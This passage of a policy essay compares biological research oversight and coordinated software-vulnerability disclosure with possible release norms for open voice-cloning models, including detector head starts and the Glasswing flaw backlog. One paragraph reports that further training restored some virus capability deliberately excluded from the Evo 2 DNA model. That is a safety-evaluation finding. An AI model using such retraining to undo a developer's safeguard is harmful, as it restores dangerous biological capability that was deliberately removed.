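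The new rules are much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the fixed list of pathogens and bars federal funding for research that has, or is substantially likely to have, any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The third outcome includes helping an agent evade detection. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, the usual term for work that gives a pathogen harmful new properties. A single independent board will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

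The policy contains two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reported in August that the rules would take effect in mid-November. The funding suspension that began under the 2025 order continues until the guidance and the review board are both in place.

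That suspension shows the harm a broad rule can do. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, told the article's reporters that the new policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that some supporters of regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. A law against releasing "undetectable" generators would draw the same complaint about vagueness if it didn't name the detectors or the error rates.

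### Open biological models

None of these policies determines whether a developer may publish an AI model trained on biological data. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational research. The 2026 policy prohibits purely computational work only when it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of barring funds for it.

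Some developers have set their own limits. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, the open DNA model it released in 2025. The developers reported that the model performed poorly on such viruses, as intended. Later that year, James Black and colleagues tested the safeguard and found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Casual users still don't get the ability with the download, but the exclusion cannot stop a skilled user who has the weights from restoring some of it.

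Evo 2's developers could identify the data they wanted to exclude, which the developer of a voice cloner cannot do. The Evo 2 result still matters for speech because it is another reason to include modified copies in any test of an open model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference between dual-use biology and generative models is the severity of the possible harm. Suppose a piece of biological research has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, and a voice cloner leads to 5,000 extra frauds of $2,000 each. The expected loss is $10 million in both cases. But officials can respond as fraud losses rise, whereas the first pandemic would already be a catastrophe. Review in advance is much more valuable when waiting to learn from the first failure would be disastrous.

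Far more people can build or modify a voice cloner than can work with dangerous pathogens, so reviewers would have many more cases. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) counts only two cases that the NSABB had ruled on in its first ten years. If 500 new or modified speech models appeared in a year and each review took 90 days, about 123 reviews would be under way at any time (500 × 90/365).

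American biology policy also relies heavily on the government's role as a funder. Epstein notes that the 2024 rules and their predecessors covered only government-funded research, and that extending them to private work would require new regulations or legislation. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. A university that publishes a voice cloner may have grants to lose, but a company that trains one with its own money has no grants at stake. The sites that host open models have more leverage over such a company, so California's hosting rule may matter more than any condition on research grants.

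No national rule can bind every developer. The Fink committee warned that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted it too. That warning applies even more strongly to models that anyone can download from abroad.

Biology's practice of reviewing work before it begins transfers better to generative models. The NSABB concluded from the H5N1 dispute that people should identify concerns early in a project, not when a paper is ready for publication. A developer planning a speech model can still build in a watermark or leave out voice cloning. But the developer cannot know in advance how often detectors will miss the finished model's clips, so it would need a second check before release. The 2024 policy similarly required researchers to stop and report if an experiment unexpectedly came within its scope.

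Detection also matters less in fraud than in biology, because existing defences against fraud can work without it. Doctors have to recognise an outbreak before they can isolate patients or choose a treatment, so a pathogen that escapes diagnosis can delay the whole response. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice can check it by calling the real person back on a known number, even if they haven't noticed that the voice is fake.

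Biology also has defences outside the laboratory, but they have gaps. For example, DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the new American screening system covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Congress would have to extend it to other buyers.

### Should lawmakers borrow the detection criterion?

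The best argument for borrowing it is that, until 2026, American policy used loss of detectability as a reason to look more closely, not as an automatic ban. Lawmakers could treat voice cloners the same way by requiring a review only when a model met three conditions:

1. It can convincingly copy a particular person from a short sample.
2. Current detectors miss its output clearly more often than they miss that of models people can already download.
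3. A safeguard that banks or other organisations actually use depends on detecting such output.

The second condition makes marginal risk part of the test, and the third excludes cases in which a detector would have made no difference. If 2 per cent of the 500 models met all three conditions, reviewers would have ten cases a year, with two or three open at any time. They could ask the developer to send samples to detector makers, warn banks or delay releasing the weights, and recommend against release only if nothing else would work.

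The wording would need care because developers seldom set out to defeat detectors. Their models' output becomes harder to detect mainly because it sounds more natural. Biology's definitions do not require intent, so a rule copied from them could cover almost every improvement in speech quality. A rule limited to deliberate evasion would be much narrower but miss a model that made a bank's detector useless by accident. It would also need an exception for researchers who create hard-to-detect samples to test detectors, or it would impede the defensive work that the Fink committee wanted to protect.

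Opponents can fairly say that most voice fraud is too common, and each loss too small, for this kind of review. British banks recorded impersonation frauds averaging about £4,000 each in 2025, and payment checks and refund rules already address many such losses. If a reviewer delayed the release of one voice-cloning model, fraudsters would often just use another, whereas only a few laboratories could have done the H5N1 work.

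This objection is persuasive for an ordinary new voice cloner. For most releases, a published detectability test and some notice to detector makers would achieve most of what a formal review could, and would be much less burdensome. The objection is weaker if one release would break a safeguard that protects millions of people. If several large banks identified callers by voice and relied on the same detector to reject clones, a model that evaded it would expose all their customers on the same day, so the banks would need time to switch to another method before anyone published the weights.

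## What the disclosure of software exploits shows

Computer security already gives defenders this kind of warning through a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. The practice grew out of a long dispute over whether to publish such flaws at all.

### The dispute over publishing flaws

People who favoured secrecy argued that publishing a flaw before a fix exists mainly helps attackers. Most users cannot repair a program themselves, so they have to wait for the vendor (the company or project that maintains it) to do so. People who favoured immediate publication, known as full disclosure, replied that attackers may have found the flaw already. They thought vendors would put off repairs until the flaw became public. Users who knew about the flaw could protect themselves, for example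 by switching off the faulty feature.

In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University announced a compromise under which it would publish the flaws people reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for a fix helped attackers because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

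### How coordinated disclosure works

The process in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* has changed little since then:

1. A researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, or to CERT/CC if they want help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take it on. It declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.
3. It contacts the vendor and sets a publication date, normally 45 days after the first attempt at contact.
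4. The vendor writes a patch, a small update that repairs the flaw, and users install it.
5. CERT/CC publishes the details, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a flaw to be published earlier than scheduled if attackers are already using it, or on a different date if fixing it requires changing an established standard.

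Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw it reports to them. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team waits another 30 days after the vendor releases a patch, so that users can install it before attackers learn the details (Willis, 2021). If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the vendor asks for a grace period and can finish within another 14 days. The deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

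In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces a flaw's existence about a week after reporting it. Willis (2025) says the notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline. The trial is meant to shorten the delay before a repair reaches products that contain code written by others. The policy still had the same 90-day and 30-day periods in mid-2026.

### What publication does to patches and attacks

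A disclosure deadline is supposed to make vendors patch flaws faster, but it can harm users if vendors miss it. Suppose attacks on a flaw cost users £1,000 a day while few people know about it, and £10,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. If the vendor takes 200 days to patch the flaw in secret, users lose £200,000. If a 90-day deadline gets the vendor to patch it on day 90, they lose £90,000. If the vendor misses that deadline and releases the patch 30 days after the flaw becomes public, they lose £390,000.

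Arora, Telang and Xu analysed this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. Without intervention, the vendor tends to release it later than is best for society, because users bear much of the harm from attacks. The public body can reduce the total harm by keeping the flaw secret for less time.

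Real vendors do seem to release patches faster after disclosure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day, raising it to 2.5 per cent would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

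The effect on attacks is less clear. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until somebody published it, then fell quickly. Patching an already known flaw reduced attacks, but patching an unknown one caused a spike that gradually declined. A likely reason is that a patch reveals the flaw to attackers before most users have installed it.

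*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. The effect was stronger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers choose times when defenders are busy.

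The case for publishing flaws therefore depends heavily on the vendor. If nobody can produce a patch, publication makes attacks happen sooner without the benefit meant to justify it.

### Describing a flaw and publishing an exploit

An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Turning a description of the flaw into an exploit takes skill and time, and users can use that time to install the patch. Project Zero's early notices preserve this delay because, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, the team withholds technical details and demonstration code until the deadline has passed.

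AI may be shortening that delay. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig (2026) reported in The Record that the researchers attributed the increase more to fast work on high-risk exploits than to a surge in previously unknown flaws. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare patches and published code.

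Voice cloning exploits a flaw in how people, and some banks, verify identity, which is that they accept a familiar voice as identification. Fraudsters have known this for years, so they learn little from another description of it. A downloadable voice cloner is much closer to a working exploit, because the user needs only a recording and someone to call.

The comparison with exploit code understates the harm of withholding a voice cloner. Exploit code has few uses besides attacking systems and testing them, so a researcher can withhold it for a month with little harm to the public. Withholding a voice cloner would deprive many lawful users, including people who are about to lose their own voice.

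### When finding outruns fixing

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that vendors can keep up with the reports, and in 2026 many could not. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reported in mid-November that the bodies that number software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, said researchers had found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

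The best-documented backlog comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source software and publishes a ledger of some of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported these counts for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
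| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Of the 5,083 flaws that had reached maintainers, the ledger marked about 4 per cent as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded 11,813 new findings but only 15 new fixes since 8 September.

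Some of the delay occurred before maintainers saw any reports. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for every report. Maintainers then had to do the same amount of checking in Anthropic's place. Of 34 reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. In *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, Caswell (2026) made the same complaint on behalf of OpenSSL, the encryption software he helps run.

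The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Attackers have also made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knew of two of the 442 that attackers had exploited, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar share for AI-discovered flaws in July.

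But even a smaller backlog can make a fixed deadline unworkable. Suppose a volunteer project receives 40 valid reports a month and can repair ten. If it repairs them in order, it will miss a 90-day deadline on every flaw that arrives after the first month. Researchers then have to either publish unpatched flaws or give up the deadline.

### What would count as a patch for a cloned voice

A software vendor controls the faulty code and can send users a fix, but with cloned voices, several groups control different parts of the problem.

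| Possible patch | Who has to act | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An updated detector | The detector's maker, then each bank or phone company that uses it | Calls that nobody checks, and the next generator |
| Replacing voice checks at a bank | The bank | Fraud in which customers make the payment themselves |
| Calling back on a known number | Every family and firm | People who are too frightened or hurried to check |
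| A better watermark | The model's developer | Copies that people have already downloaded |

The developer of a voice cloner is more like a researcher with a working exploit than like a software vendor, even though it made the software. The weakness is in banks' procedures and people's habits, which the developer cannot repair.

A bank that identifies callers by voice is the closest match to a software vendor. It runs the faulty system and can replace the voice check, but it needs longer to do so than most vendors need to fix their software. CERT/CC's exception for changes to established standards therefore fits better than its usual 45-day disclosure deadline.

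Families have no equivalent of a software vendor that can fix the weakness cloned voices exploit. A developer can warn the public that cloned voices are improving, but each household has to decide for itself to check an urgent call.

### Do security norms transfer to AI?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security. Its main example was GPT-2. OpenAI had called the model's staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and critics of the release also drew the comparison with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated the model, objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

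Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain most if they can use the published work but could not have produced it, like a scam group that can install a voice cloner but not train one. Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, an effective defence exists, and people can adopt it cheaply.

Disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The researcher knew of no complete remedy except replacing the master-key system, which each building would have had to do by hand.

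They expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software, because it tends to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The employee treated the voice as strong evidence of identity, a habit that is useful and hard to change.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that detectors can solve the problem of fakes. Checking phone calls might require surveillance and a lot of computing power, and would raise false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes, which they consider a reason not to make detectors freely available. Knott and colleagues would require developers to make them freely available. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They leave out the other benefits of open research, so this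 is not a complete argument against publishing.

Later evidence supports their point about habits, since listeners usually accept a good voice clone as the same speaker. But British losses from impersonation fraud have fallen, probably in part because of bank warnings and payment controls. Payments are digital and a few large institutions handle most of them, so a change at those institutions can reach millions of customers without changing how they judge a voice.

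Software has also become harder to defend than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed. A patch that takes two weeks to write does not help much if it is queued behind hundreds of others. The two fields now look more alike than they did in 2020, partly because computer security has got worse.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that similar work is already public or soon will be. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is sensible for a professional body writing rules for every developer, but less useful to a single developer when equivalent voice cloners are already free to download.

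### Giving detector makers a head start

An updated detector is an imperfect patch, but a developer can directly help people produce it sooner. It can send detector makers samples of a new model's output, or let them use the model on its own servers, before it publishes the weights. If they need d days to adapt and get the samples s days before release, the time without an updated detector after release is

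exposure = d − s, or zero if s is larger than d.

Suppose detector makers need 60 days to update their detectors for a new model. If they first hear the model on the day of release, the exposure lasts 60 days. If they receive samples 45 days early, it lasts 15. If banks then take another 30 days to install the update, early samples reduce the total exposure from 90 days to 45.

The benefit depends on which frauds the updated detector would stop. If frauds that require the new model cost £10,000 a day, 45 days' notice saves £450,000. If fraudsters can already download a model as convincing and as hard to detect, the saving is close to zero, because they do not need the new one. The samples might still be useful if the two models leave similar traces.

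Publishing samples before the weights gives researchers time to build a detector, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. OpenAI published sample texts from the full GPT-2 model six months before it released the weights, yet its detector fell short of the accuracy OpenAI thought platforms would need.

Project Glasswing offers some evidence about early access in security. In an early account, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest software release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the project as a success. These partners also have large security teams, and the volunteers at curl had a worse experience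 with the project's reports.

A norm for voice cloners could copy several features of coordinated disclosure:

- **A fixed date.** The developer would publish after, say, 45 days even if some detector makers were not ready, so no detector company could veto a release. It would wait longer only if the model defeated a safeguard that many people relied on, such as a large bank's voice check.
- **Samples before weights.** If somebody leaks a set of clips, nobody can use them to run the model. Leaked weights would defeat the purpose of waiting.
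- **Useful samples.** Detector makers need labelled clips in several languages, including some that have passed through phone codecs, and permission to train on them.
- **Equal access.** Commercial companies and university groups should receive the samples on the same day, or the developer could give a favoured company an advantage over its competitors.
- **Some selection.** The developer should first test the model against current detectors. If they already recognise its output, 45 days' notice adds little, and detector makers with hundreds of sample sets to examine would have the same problem as curl's volunteers.

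The developer could also give early notice, as Project Zero does, by telling banks when a new voice cloner will be released, but not publishing which detectors miss it. Meanwhile, it could offer the model as a hosted service with consent checks, so that people who need a synthetic voice would not have to wait 45 days.
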